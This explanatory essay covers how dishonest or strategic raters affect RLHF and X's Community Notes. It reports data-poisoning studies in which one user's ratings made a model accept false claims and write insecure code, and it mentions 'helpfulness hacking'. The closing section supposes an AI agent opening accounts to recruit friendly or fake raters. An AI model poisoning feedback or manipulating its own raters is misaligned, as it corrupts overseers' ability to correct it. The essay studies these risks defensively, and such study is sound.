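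The panel could serve as a check on that stream, though. A developer could ask it to rate a sample of the answers that users had already rated, and look for questions on which the two groups differ sharply. A gap might come from fake accounts or from honest differences between volunteers and everyone else, but the developer would know which ratings to investigate before training on them.

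## How far can a few real raters steer the model?

A rater with one account and a verified identity can still lie about which answer is better. The lie's effect on the model depends on how the developer combines the ratings and whether anyone else rates similar answers.

### One liar among ten raters

Kleine Buening and colleagues study raters who misreport because they want a model that suits them better. In their setting, k raters each compare n pairs of answers that the developer chose in advance. Every answer y has a list of known features, φ(y), and rater i's reward is a weighted sum of them:

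$$r_i(y) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(y)$$

The weights θ_i measure how much rater i values each feature. An honest rater chooses between answers with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that follow from those weights, while a strategic rater chooses as someone with different weights would. The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across all raters. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a better model, judged by their true weights, by pretending to have different ones.

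Their simplest example has two raters. Suppose one cares only about warmth and the other only about accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on accuracy. If both raters report honestly, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater claims to dislike accuracy as much as she likes warmth, A's total drops to 0.5 and B wins. Her reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which protects whoever is worst off, because she can pretend A leaves her badly off.

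A single liar can do much more damage than this. The table gives illustrative numbers for the worst case with ten raters. The method estimates each rater's weights, allows weights up to 9, and adds everyone's rewards together.

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | True weight of each of nine raters | Tenth rater's true weight | Tenth rater's reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful detail | 9.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
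| Humour | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bold type | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

If all ten raters report honestly, A beats B by 89.1 to 0.1. But if the tenth rater claims to care only about bold type, which matters to none of them, B's total rises to 90 and B wins. The tenth rater gains 0.1 by lying, and the other nine lose 9.9 each.

The lie works partly because no one else has a view on bold type that could offset it, and partly because the honest raters use only a ninth of the permitted scale. Scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would defeat this particular lie, but it would also hide how strongly people feel.

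Most developers pool the comparisons instead of estimating each rater's weights, which limits one dishonest rater's influence. Someone who prefers an answer by 1 unit would honestly choose it 73% of the time, but could exaggerate by choosing it every time. If that person is one of 100 equally active raters, exaggerating raises the answer's share of the pooled choices by only 0.27 percentage points. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that such exaggeration always benefits the rater at least slightly in ordinary RLHF, if rewards are linear and the training questions resemble the ones users ask. It also proves that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof if all raters are already completely decisive, because they cannot exaggerate any further.

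That second result assumes the finished model chooses each of two answers about as often as the raters did. Once reinforcement learning has magnified the differences in reward, the outcome depends on which answer ranks highest, and raters can manipulate a Borda count no matter how decisive they are.

### Why strategyproof training can be so costly

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that gives raters no reason to lie must sometimes produce a very poor model, even with unlimited data.

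The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature, and each voter becomes a rater who gives a reward of 1 to their favourite, slightly less than 1 to their second choice and almost nothing to the rest. A strategyproof training method would then pick a winner without giving any voter a reason to lie. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, if at least three candidates can win and the rule involves no chance, only a dictatorship has this property, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins. A later version for rules that involve chance adds only lotteries over dictatorships and rules that choose between two candidates fixed in advance.

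Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer but share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them, or 9.9 in total. A dictator, whether permanent or drawn by lot, would pick their own favourite, which has a total value of about 1. Restricting the choice to two answers doesn't help when there are many answers, because the shared second choice is unlikely to be one of the two. The strategyproof method therefore does about ten times worse than the best one. In general, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters it does k times worse in the worst case.

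This limits what a method can guarantee, but typical losses could be much smaller. *Algorithmic Impact* tested a lottery between raters on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The lottery lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare. In theory, the lottery can do terribly when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, but that pattern didn't arise in the four datasets.

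The theorem also doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where a majority vote is strategyproof. *Algorithmic Impact* uses this to build methods with a separate vote on each two-way choice. This could suit a system that only approves or rejects requests, but a chatbot usually has far more than two possible answers.

### Taking the median of raters' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is nearly strategyproof under extra assumptions. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's choices most probable. It has five steps:

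1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate, which is narrower for raters who made more comparisons.
3. Take the median weight on each feature, for every combination of weights within the margins. This gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score each possible policy, meaning each way the model could behave, by its reward under the least favourable median in the range.
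5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The caution in the fourth step guards against a policy that looks good only because of errors in the estimates.

Suppose five raters have weights of −3, −2, −1, −1 and 1 on plain layout, where a negative weight means that the rater prefers tables. The mean is −1.2 and the median is −1, so the model should use tables under either measure. If the fifth rater reports 9 instead of 1, the mean rises to 0.4, which favors plain layout, but the median stays at −1 and still favors tables. The fifth rater could move the median by reporting −10, but it would fall to −2, further from the plain layout that rater prefers. In the example with ten raters, nine of the weights on bold type are zero, so the median is also zero and A wins.

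The guarantee depends on three main assumptions. First, each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of features the developer already knows. Second, the developer must be able to set each feature of the model's answers independently of the others. Then a rater has no reason to lie about accuracy to get more warmth, as in the example with two raters, because the model could have both. But real answers involve trade-offs, such as the one between brevity and thoroughness. Third, each rater's comparisons must cover the whole range of answers the model might learn to give, because a lie could push the model towards any of them.

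If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof under these assumptions. With estimated weights, a rater can still gain a little by lying, but with probability 1 − δ the gain is no more than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, C is a constant, and κ_i is larger when rater i's comparisons cover the possible answers poorly. Four times as many comparisons per rater would halve this limit.

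More comparisons help because an honest rater with a mild preference can seem, by chance, to have the opposite preference. Suppose someone picks the funnier answer 55% of the time. Over nine comparisons, there is a 38% chance that they pick the duller answer more often. They could avoid that risk by exaggerating and picking the funnier answer every time. Over 901 comparisons, the risk falls to about 0.1%, so they have almost no reason to exaggerate.

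The method needs a lot of data from each rater. It guarantees a limit on how far the model falls short of the best one, but part of that limit grows in proportion to k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters, d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. A developer that doubles the number of raters therefore needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part the same. Meta's Community Alignment dataset has about 3,200 raters with around 60 comparisons each, which makes k√(d/n) more than 400 even with a single feature, so the guarantee is probably too loose to be useful.

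The median also gives the same result whether a rater is lying or has a strong need. Suppose the fifth rater uses a screen reader that garbles tables, and her true weight on plain layout is 9. The numbers are the same as before, so she loses again, even though plain layout has the higher total value. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the median approaches the average as more raters join. That holds if tastes are spread evenly around the average, but here, even with a million raters in the same mix of views, the median would still be −1 and the average 0.4.

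### What one user's feedback changed

A median needs several people with views on the same feature, but a user who rates answers on an obscure subject may be the only one rating them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much one ordinary user could change a model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They simulated a user who could write prompts and rate the replies, but could not write the replies or edit the training data.

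In the standard test, this user supplied 200 of 2,000 ratings. The model began to accept claims about an animal that doesn't exist. When it had to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, it picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. In separate tests, the model chose false financial news about 81% of the time, compared with 34% without the attack, and wrote code with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Its scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer that checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

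The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 hostile ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this happened because the hostile ratings all favored the same change, while the ordinary ones concerned other subjects and did little to counter it. The lie about bold type worked for much the same reason.

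In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible theoretical conclusion. They calculate how many false comparisons an attacker needs to impose a chosen behaviour. The number depends on how much data the developer already has and whether those data favour the behaviour. When training also penalises departures from the starting model, the number depends on how far the behaviour is from what that model would do. Their attacker knows everything about the training and can construct almost any comparison, so a real user would probably need more of them.

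In the MIT study, the changes carried over only partly to new prompts. The model repeated the false claims when answering multiple-choice questions that the attacker had never asked. But when the researchers asked open-ended questions about the animal or the news, it gave its original answers, even with up to 2,000 hostile ratings. With 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, false claims appeared in 16% of its open-ended answers. The security flaw carried over more easily, perhaps because the model could already write such code and training only had to make it more likely to do so.

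The effect also depended on the training method. Most of the tests used KTO, which trains a model directly on separate good and bad ratings. Under direct preference optimisation, the effect was only about 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results, which seems to overstate the similarity.

This test differed from a commercial system. The researchers used small open models with about 7 billion parameters, and took the ordinary ratings from a public dataset instead of from real users. They didn't filter out suspicious accounts or limit how much one person could contribute. Companies also tend to mix users' clicks with other signals. In Meta's experiment with hearts, for example, the clicks had a weight of at most 0.3. So a few hundred ratings can be enough to change an unprotected model, but the same number may not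 change ChatGPT.

Still, ratings are so scarce that one busy user could matter on a real platform. One person who added 200 ratings to the 200 or so in the study of Google's coding assistant would have supplied half the total. That person would have been very easy to notice, and a limit of five ratings per user would have cut their share to about 2%. An attacker could get around the limit with multiple accounts.

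### A contractor who chose the worst answers

Paid raters can misreport too. One contractor told Cox they had worked on models for various AI companies and sometimes chose the worst answers on purpose, to sabotage the training. At other times they weren't concentrating and chose at random. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating.

One anonymous person's account can't show how common sabotage is, but the contractor's doubts are reasonable. Suppose 200 equally active raters compare the same answers, and the better answer normally wins 73% of the time. If one of them always picks the worse answer, the better one still wins 72.6% of the time. The damage could be larger on a specialised subject with only two or three raters, especially where each pair of answers gets a single label.

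A strategyproof method wouldn't have stopped this contractor, because it removes the incentive to lie for people who want a model that suits them, and this person wanted a bad model. Taking the median would limit the damage as long as most of the other raters were honest. Gold questions with obvious answers would probably catch someone who always chose the worst option, but might miss someone who did so occasionally.

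### Paying for honest answers

The impossibility result covers only methods that don't use money, so payments offer a way around it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several kinds. One adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment from auction theory, which charges participants for the loss they cause others by changing the outcome.

Suppose the five raters' weights on layout are dollar amounts. If the model switched to plain layout, four of them would lose $7 in total, so a fifth rater who causes the switch pays $7. A liar who values plain layout at only $1 would end up $6 worse off. The screen-reader user, who values it at $9, would end up $2 better off. The payment distinguishes her from the liar, which the median could not do, but it charges a disabled person for answers she can read. If she could afford only $5, she would lose the vote. Kleine Buening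 and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real settings.

Other schemes pay raters for their answers. The simplest, output agreement, pays a rater when their answer matches another rater's. If 80% of raters prefer A and a match earns $1, a rater who prefers B expects to earn 20 cents by answering honestly and 80 cents by lying, so the scheme rewards dissenters for hiding their views.

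Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, treats dissenting raters better. Raters give their own answer and guess how others will answer, and the scheme pays more for answers that are more common than people guessed. If raters expect 10% to choose B and 20% do, those who chose B earn a bonus even though it is unpopular. If raters expect 30%, those who chose B lose money because others overestimated their numbers. The scheme also needs many raters for each pair of answers, which developers rarely have.

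Contractors may also need a reason to make an effort. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, models raters who decide both how hard to work and whether to tell the truth. But it is hard to know what to reward. Preference comparisons usually have no answer key, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that the quality of the finished model reveals very little about any one rater's work.

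A developer could also train a payment rule by computer and search for lies that would be profitable under it. An and Du warn that in similar work on auctions, a weak search can miss the most profitable lies, so the rule looks safer than it is.

### Giving some raters more weight

Developers can instead give more weight to raters with a good record. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, designed such a method for questions whose answers become known later, such as whether a road was congested. Raters report a probability, and after each round the platform updates their weight:

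$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\,\big(1-\alpha \times \text{average squared error}\big)$$

The constant α controls how quickly weights fall. People do best by reporting their true belief because it gives the lowest expected squared error. Someone who thinks congestion is 60% likely expects a squared error of 0.24 by reporting 60%, and 0.40 by reporting 100%. A cruder rule can reward exaggeration. Hao and Duan consider one that gives full weight to forecasts within 0.2 of the result, half weight to those within 0.5, and none to the rest. Under that rule, the same person would expect a weight of 0.3 for reporting 60% and 0.6 for reporting 80% or more.

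The median is a poor choice for questions like these because it ignores that one rater may be much more accurate than the rest. Hao and Duan show that a strategic rater can also gain weight under methods that estimate reliability from agreement, such as Dawid–Skene, simply by siding with the majority.

Their method assumes that raters want to keep as much weight as possible over time. A rater who cared about one answer could report accurately for months and then use the accumulated weight for a single lie about that answer.

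The larger problem is that matters of taste have no later result to check ratings against. If a developer uses the majority's view in place of the truth, honest dissenters lose weight in every round. With α at 0.1, someone who firmly disagrees with the majority on a fifth of the questions would, after 100 rounds, have 13% of the weight of someone who always agrees.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a test for ordinary users, who have no contracts and take no entry exams. The test shows them answers from two models, one known to be better, and treats a preference for the better model as a sign of careful rating. This should identify people who click at random. But someone who prefers the weaker model's answers because they are shorter would also look careless and lose influence.

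### Discounting unusual labels

Robust estimation limits the influence of individual labels that fit badly with the rest of the data, without needing a record for each rater. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) presents a robust version of direct preference optimisation that also identifies probable mislabels. Fujisawa et al. found substantial noise in Anthropic's early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and removing the suspect labels improved the models they trained.

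The method can help against careless raters and against saboteurs who are few enough to stand out. It would have more trouble with a user who lies about a subject nobody else has rated, since there may be no other labels to check the lie against. It could also discard honest minority opinions. If four fifths of raters prefer tables, a screen-reader user's choices against tables look like errors, and the average approval score might rise after the developer removes them.

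Before deleting suspect labels, a developer can check who supplied them. Labels that come mostly from one account suggest a careless or dishonest rater. If they come from many unconnected people who object to the same thing, the developer has probably found a real disagreement.

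## What does the Community Notes system on X show?

In the Community Notes programme, volunteers on the social network X write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach called bridging. The programme began in 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced their own versions.

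AI models have written notes on X since September 2025, and the most active one learns from the volunteers' ratings. X publishes the ratings and the code that combines them, so outsiders can study this rater pool much more closely than the ones behind commercial chatbots.

### How bridging works

The algorithm counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

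$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the overall leniency of raters, i_u is this rater's extra leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n, so it raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign. The algorithm estimates all these numbers together from past ratings, by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. Raters never state their viewpoints. In practice, raters with negative viewpoints tend to be on the political left and those with positive viewpoints on the right.

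According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the main model publishes a note if its estimated helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. Since late 2025, a second model has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters, each with a viewpoint of −0.5, and 20 right-leaning raters, each with a viewpoint of 0.5, rate two notes. For simplicity, the two leniency terms add up to 0.17 for everyone. The algorithm in effect fits a straight line to each note's ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The line's height at zero is the rating a neutral person would give, and subtracting 0.17 from it gives the note's helpfulness. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint.

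| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 80 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Predicted rating from a neutral person | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness before the penalty | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Helpfulness after the penalty | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Viewpoint after the penalty | −0.95 | −0.07 |
| Result | Not published | Published |

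In a simple vote, note A would win by 80 to 70. Under bridging, each right-leaning rater has about 3.5 times the effective weight of each left-leaning one, which gives the two sides a nearly equal say. Unlike a developer who reweights raters by group, X doesn't need to ask about anyone's politics to do this. But bridging can't distinguish a partisan note from a true one that half the raters refuse to accept, so most people on X won't see note A even if it is accurate.

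The penalty matters most when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as adding nine ratings of zero helpfulness. Under the same assumptions as before, a note that both sides rate alike needs an average rating of 0.93 if it has ten ratings, but only 0.61 if it has a hundred. This keeps X from publishing notes because a few enthusiasts rated them highly, but it also leaves many good notes waiting for more ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every other check in the main model. A third of them would have qualified if they had kept receiving equally good ratings. Among those that were at least six months old, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

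*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) shows that a "not helpful" rating sometimes raises a note's score. This can happen when the existing raters have similar viewpoints and a more extreme person on the same side dislikes the note. The new rating makes the fitted line steeper, which raises the note's score because the score is the line's height at viewpoint zero.

### AI writers join the volunteers

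On 2 September 2025, X admitted the first AI writer through its AI Note Writer API, which lets anyone connect a model to receive posts that users have flagged and propose notes on them. Human volunteers still do all the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, explain that a new AI writer must first submit 50 trial notes. Automatic checks look for working links and abusive language, and a model trained on past ratings predicts how helpful people would find the notes. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 later published notes for rating.

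The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which X's own Community Notes team runs through the same interface. Between 2 and 29 June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that reached helpful status, and its notes received 22% of volunteers' ratings. These shares imply that its notes were about 1.6 times as likely as other notes to reach helpful status, and that each received about 40% as many ratings. Better writing explains only part of this, because the Community Writer also chooses promising posts and withdraws notes that start badly.

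Its design follows reinforcement learning from community feedback, a method Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Several of them work at X. A reward model learns to predict how different kinds of rater would judge a note. The developer combines these predictions into an expected helpfulness score, as the bridging algorithm would, and trains the writing model to score well. With the 100 raters in the example, this method would favour note B, whereas ordinary RLHF would favour note A because it pools everyone's choices.

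Miller and colleagues say only that their main writing model, a customised version of Grok, is trained using what people previously found helpful, so it is hard to tell how closely the training follows the proposal. They also use volunteers' past ratings to train one model that picks posts and another that rejects weak drafts. A further check compares each draft with the 100 most recent notes that succeeded and the 100 most recent that failed.

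Ratings also determine how many notes an AI writer can publish each day. X calculates the writer's hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by its total number of notes. The daily limit rises steeply with the hit rate.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% therefore raises the daily limit tenfold. Human writers have no such limit, but their hit rate averages about 1.4% among notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings. An AI writer with that rate would be allowed roughly five notes a day. An AI writer's limit also falls to five if at least three of its last five notes with a verdict were rated not helpful, and to two after a longer run of failures.

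The Community Writer also deletes its own weak notes. Every 60 seconds, a statistical model checks each note's ratings, sorted into three groups by the raters' viewpoints. The model can delete a note after three or four ratings if it predicts with very high confidence that the note will fail. From the fifth rating onwards, the required confidence is lower. Deleted notes still count in the hit rate, so the Community Writer can't raise its hit rate by deleting weak notes.

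### Analysis: does the Community Writer change whose verdicts count?

The published rules suggest that choosing posts and deleting notes early could both change which raters have influence, but Miller and colleagues did not measure either effect.

Choosing posts affects which opinions volunteers get to express. The largest supply of posts that X offers to AI writers covers 73% of the posts on which people wrote helpful notes. After the Community Writer drops those that look unpromising, 56% remain. A post that divides raters is less likely to end up with a helpful note, so the Community Writer has an incentive to skip it, even if many people would value an explanation. People can still write a note themselves, which limits the harm. But the model that picks posts learns partly from the Community Writer's own successes, so the next time X trains that model, it could rate the subjects that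 the Community Writer neglects as even less promising.

Early deletion gives more influence to whoever rates first. Suppose 90% of left-leaning raters and 60% of right-leaning raters would approve a note, which should be enough for publication. If the first three raters all lean right, the chance that all three reject it is 6.4%, compared with 1.6% if each rater is equally likely to lean left or right. The deletion model can allow for this because it has the raters' viewpoints, but three ratings are very little evidence of how everyone else would rate the note.

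The Community Writer's deletions can also affect the filter that X uses to remove unreliable raters. *Contributor helpfulness scores*, an older version of Community Notes' official documentation, says that X counts a person's ratings only if at least 66% of them match the notes' final verdicts. Only notes with a final verdict of helpful or not helpful affect this percentage. If the Community Writer deletes a bad note before it gets a verdict, the people who correctly rejected it get no credit.

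Suppose a demanding rater has judged ten notes that end up helpful and ten that end up unhelpful. She approves only five of the helpful notes but rejects all the unhelpful ones, so she matches 15 of 20 verdicts, or 75%, which is enough for X to count her ratings. If the Community Writer deletes six of the unhelpful notes early, she matches 9 of 14, or 64%, and X stops counting her ratings. A rater who approves everything goes from 50% to 71%, and X starts counting theirs. Neither rater has changed their behaviour, so the deletions would select for lenient raters.

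The effect may be small in practice, because only a few people rate a note before it is deleted and X may have changed the filter. X could avoid the effect by giving raters credit for rejecting notes that an AI writer later withdraws.

Miller and colleagues call human contributors the "ultimate authority" over notes. These volunteers decide which notes appear, so they have more power than most raters. But they are self-selected, and X's staff set the threshold, the filter and the algorithm. The volunteers therefore don't meet Coyne's conditions for authority, which include a random or representative sample.

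### How raters judge AI-written notes

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer on X between November 2025 and January 2026. This writer was independent of the Community Writer, although both researchers had worked with X's staff on the earlier proposal. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes from the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

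The AI's notes reached "helpful" status less often than human notes (13% compared with 18%), but this comparison is unfair to the AI because the bridging algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI's notes usually appeared later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes.

Individual ratings, by contrast, favored the AI's notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human ones, and right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker describe this as an advantage across the political spectrum, which seems generous given how small it was among right-leaning raters. They also recalculated helpfulness using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes averaged 0.21 and the human ones 0.18,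 but the difference in how many would have reached helpful status was not statistically significant.

Raters more often praised the AI's sources and less often called its notes biased. However, when they criticised a note, they were more likely to call it unnecessary if the AI had written it (37% compared with 26%). Often, this was because the AI had treated a joke or a personal opinion as a factual error.

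X labels AI-written notes, and some raters may have scored those notes higher or lower because of the label. The study also measured approval rather than accuracy. Li and colleagues had warned that a model trained for helpfulness could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, a risk they call "helpfulness hacking".

### When raters help rewrite the notes

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises after people rate them and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes published by early May, on 10,600 posts.

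An AI, Grok, decides which suggestions to use. Its next version of a note reflected about 38% of suggestions that criticised a source, 31% of those about wording, 4% of objections to using AI at all, and 1% of moral or personal judgments. That may be sensible for fact-checking, but it gives people who want a better-sourced AI note far more influence than people who don't want an AI note at all.

Those who took part had made an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and their viewpoints were more polarised. Improvements tended to be larger after suggestions from the most active raters and smaller after suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints.

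Notes improved with revision, and notes with more versions improved more. But only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, and 22% rated the fifth. The bridging algorithm adjusts for differences in raters' leniency and viewpoint, although some of the apparent improvement could still come from the change of raters.

Of the collaborative notes, 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. De and colleagues think a lack of ratings is a major reason. The median collaborative note attracted five raters across all its versions, but a note generally needs about ten ratings to qualify. Collaborative notes may also deal with harder posts, since about three quarters of the posts they addressed had no other note.

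### A simulation of bad raters

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they knew. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, spread as unevenly as on X.

The algorithm failed to publish many helpful notes even when everyone was honest. In a small test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as X's, it missed roughly 30–40% of them, even without political polarisation.

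The researchers then added bad raters, who judged notes below the 0.4 threshold honestly but reversed their verdicts on notes above it. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published none of the truly helpful notes, and every note it did publish was below the threshold. The bad raters didn't need to coordinate. If they misbehaved only about 70% of the time, more than 20% of raters had to be bad to produce the same result.

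The simulation counts a note as unhelpful even if it falls just short of 0.4, so a note "below the standard" isn't necessarily terrible. Bad raters rate such a note honestly, so it can get better ratings than a note that deserves to be published.

In another version, bad raters targeted only helpful notes with one political viewpoint. They could suppress nearly all of these notes by making up between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the other raters were and whether those others mainly rated notes from one side. Notes with the opposite viewpoint were hardly affected. This seems the more realistic danger, since people have an obvious motive to protect their own side's posts from correction.

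### Why the filter fails, and what the simulation assumes

In the simulation, the filter's two-thirds cut-off caught most of the bad raters while they were rare. When they made up more than about 12% of raters, they changed the results so much that their ratings no longer looked wrong.

X's documentation suggests how this could happen. Suppose a bad rater has rejected ten helpful notes and correctly rejected ten unhelpful ones. If all 20 notes get the right verdict, the rater matches only half of the verdicts and the filter removes the rater. But if the helpful notes remain without a verdict, only the other ten count, and the rater has a perfect record. Truong and colleagues got much the same results with the filter switched off, so it seems to have offered little protection. When bad raters targeted one side, most of the raters the filter removed were honest.

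These results depend on the strong assumptions that bad raters can tell exactly which notes are helpful enough to publish, that these raters are scattered at random among the notes, and that everyone's politics can be placed on a single line. The 12% figure comes from one simulated dataset for each combination of settings, and the simulation left out several of X's other safeguards.

The data that Truong and colleagues started from included 1.15 million raters, so twelve per cent, the share needed to collapse the whole system, would be about 138,000 bad raters. An attack on a single note would need far fewer. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reports that the owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to vote down a note on one of his posts. The note lost its helpful status after about a day. Reporters found at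 least 20 similar appeals from that channel and another. The appeal may not have caused the change, since notes sometimes lose their status as more ordinary ratings arrive, but it shows that people try to influence the results.

### The designers' response

X's staff haven't directly rebutted the simulation in their own research. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, describe it as concurrent work that their study complements. They examined the opposite problem, in which a small group makes a poor note appear to have support across viewpoints. Under the core algorithm alone, fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The accounts adding those ratings would need rating histories that made them look politically diverse. Selvam and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $30 for one note.

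They point to several safeguards outside the core algorithm. X looks for accounts that often rate the same notes together, requires some helpful ratings from both sides, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It has also added a check that scores a note using only ratings from people X asked to rate it, not from those who found it themselves. If this score differs too much from the regular one, X doesn't publish the note. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts, raising the cost of an attack to about $3,000.

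This is a good defence against false approval, and works on the same principle as inviting raters from a register. It does much less to solve the problem that Truong and colleagues found, because it can only block notes, not rescue those that bad raters have suppressed. Looking for accounts that act together may catch an organised campaign, but would probably miss people who reject good notes independently.

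A change to the algorithm might help with both problems. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the current model, after accounting for viewpoint, gives every rater equal influence on a note's estimated quality. Their version also estimates how closely each person's ratings follow quality, and gives more weight to people whose ratings follow it closely. On widely seen notes, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy, and simulated attacks moved its scores much less.

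But no one knows a real note's true quality, so the model has to infer it from the same ratings. Like the Dawid–Skene method, it could therefore give less weight to careful people who hold an unusual view. X could test for this by asking a random sample of contributors to rate the notes on which the two versions disagree.

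## Can an AI change who rates it?

An AI can affect its own rater pool in three ways. Users it annoys may leave and stop giving it low ratings. Training may favour behaviour that works on a few easily misled raters, so that they influence the model far out of proportion to their number. And an AI agent, which can take actions such as opening accounts, might deliberately recruit friendly raters, exclude critical ones or invent fake ones.

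Users can leave even if nothing rewards the AI for losing them, but training gives an AI an incentive to change its pool of raters only if three conditions hold. The AI's actions must affect who rates it, who rates it must affect its reward, and training must credit those actions with the later reward. A model rated by contractors usually fails the first condition, because the company decides who sees which answers. A chatbot trained on its users' clicks meets the first two. Hillel and colleagues note that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new user feedback, so one version's effect on the user base can carry over to the next version.

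### When dissatisfied users leave

Suppose a chatbot has 2,000 users in two equal groups. The first group approves of 90% of the chatbot's answers and the second approves of 40%. Each month, the first group keeps 95% of its members and the second keeps 80%. Nobody joins, and neither the chatbot nor anyone's opinion of it changes.

| Month | First group | Second group | First group's share | Average approval |
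|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 65% |
| 3 | 857 | 512 | 63% | 71% |
| 6 | 735 | 262 | 74% | 77% |
| 12 | 540 | 69 | 89% | 84% |

If each user rates one answer a month, total approvals fall from 1,300 to about 510. But a developer who saw only the last column might think the chatbot had improved a great deal.

New users slow this change but don't necessarily stop it. If 50 people join each group every month, the first group stays at 1,000 while the second shrinks towards 250, and average approval approaches 80%.

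In this example the chatbot never learns from its ratings. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when a developer keeps retraining a system on whoever is still using it. In their model, the number of users in group k changes each round as follows:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

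Here λ_k is the number of users in the group, R_k is the group's average loss (how badly the system serves it), ν(R_k) is the share of its users who stay when the loss is R_k, and b_k is the number of newcomers. A group that shrinks counts for less in the next round of training, so the system serves it worse and more of its members leave.

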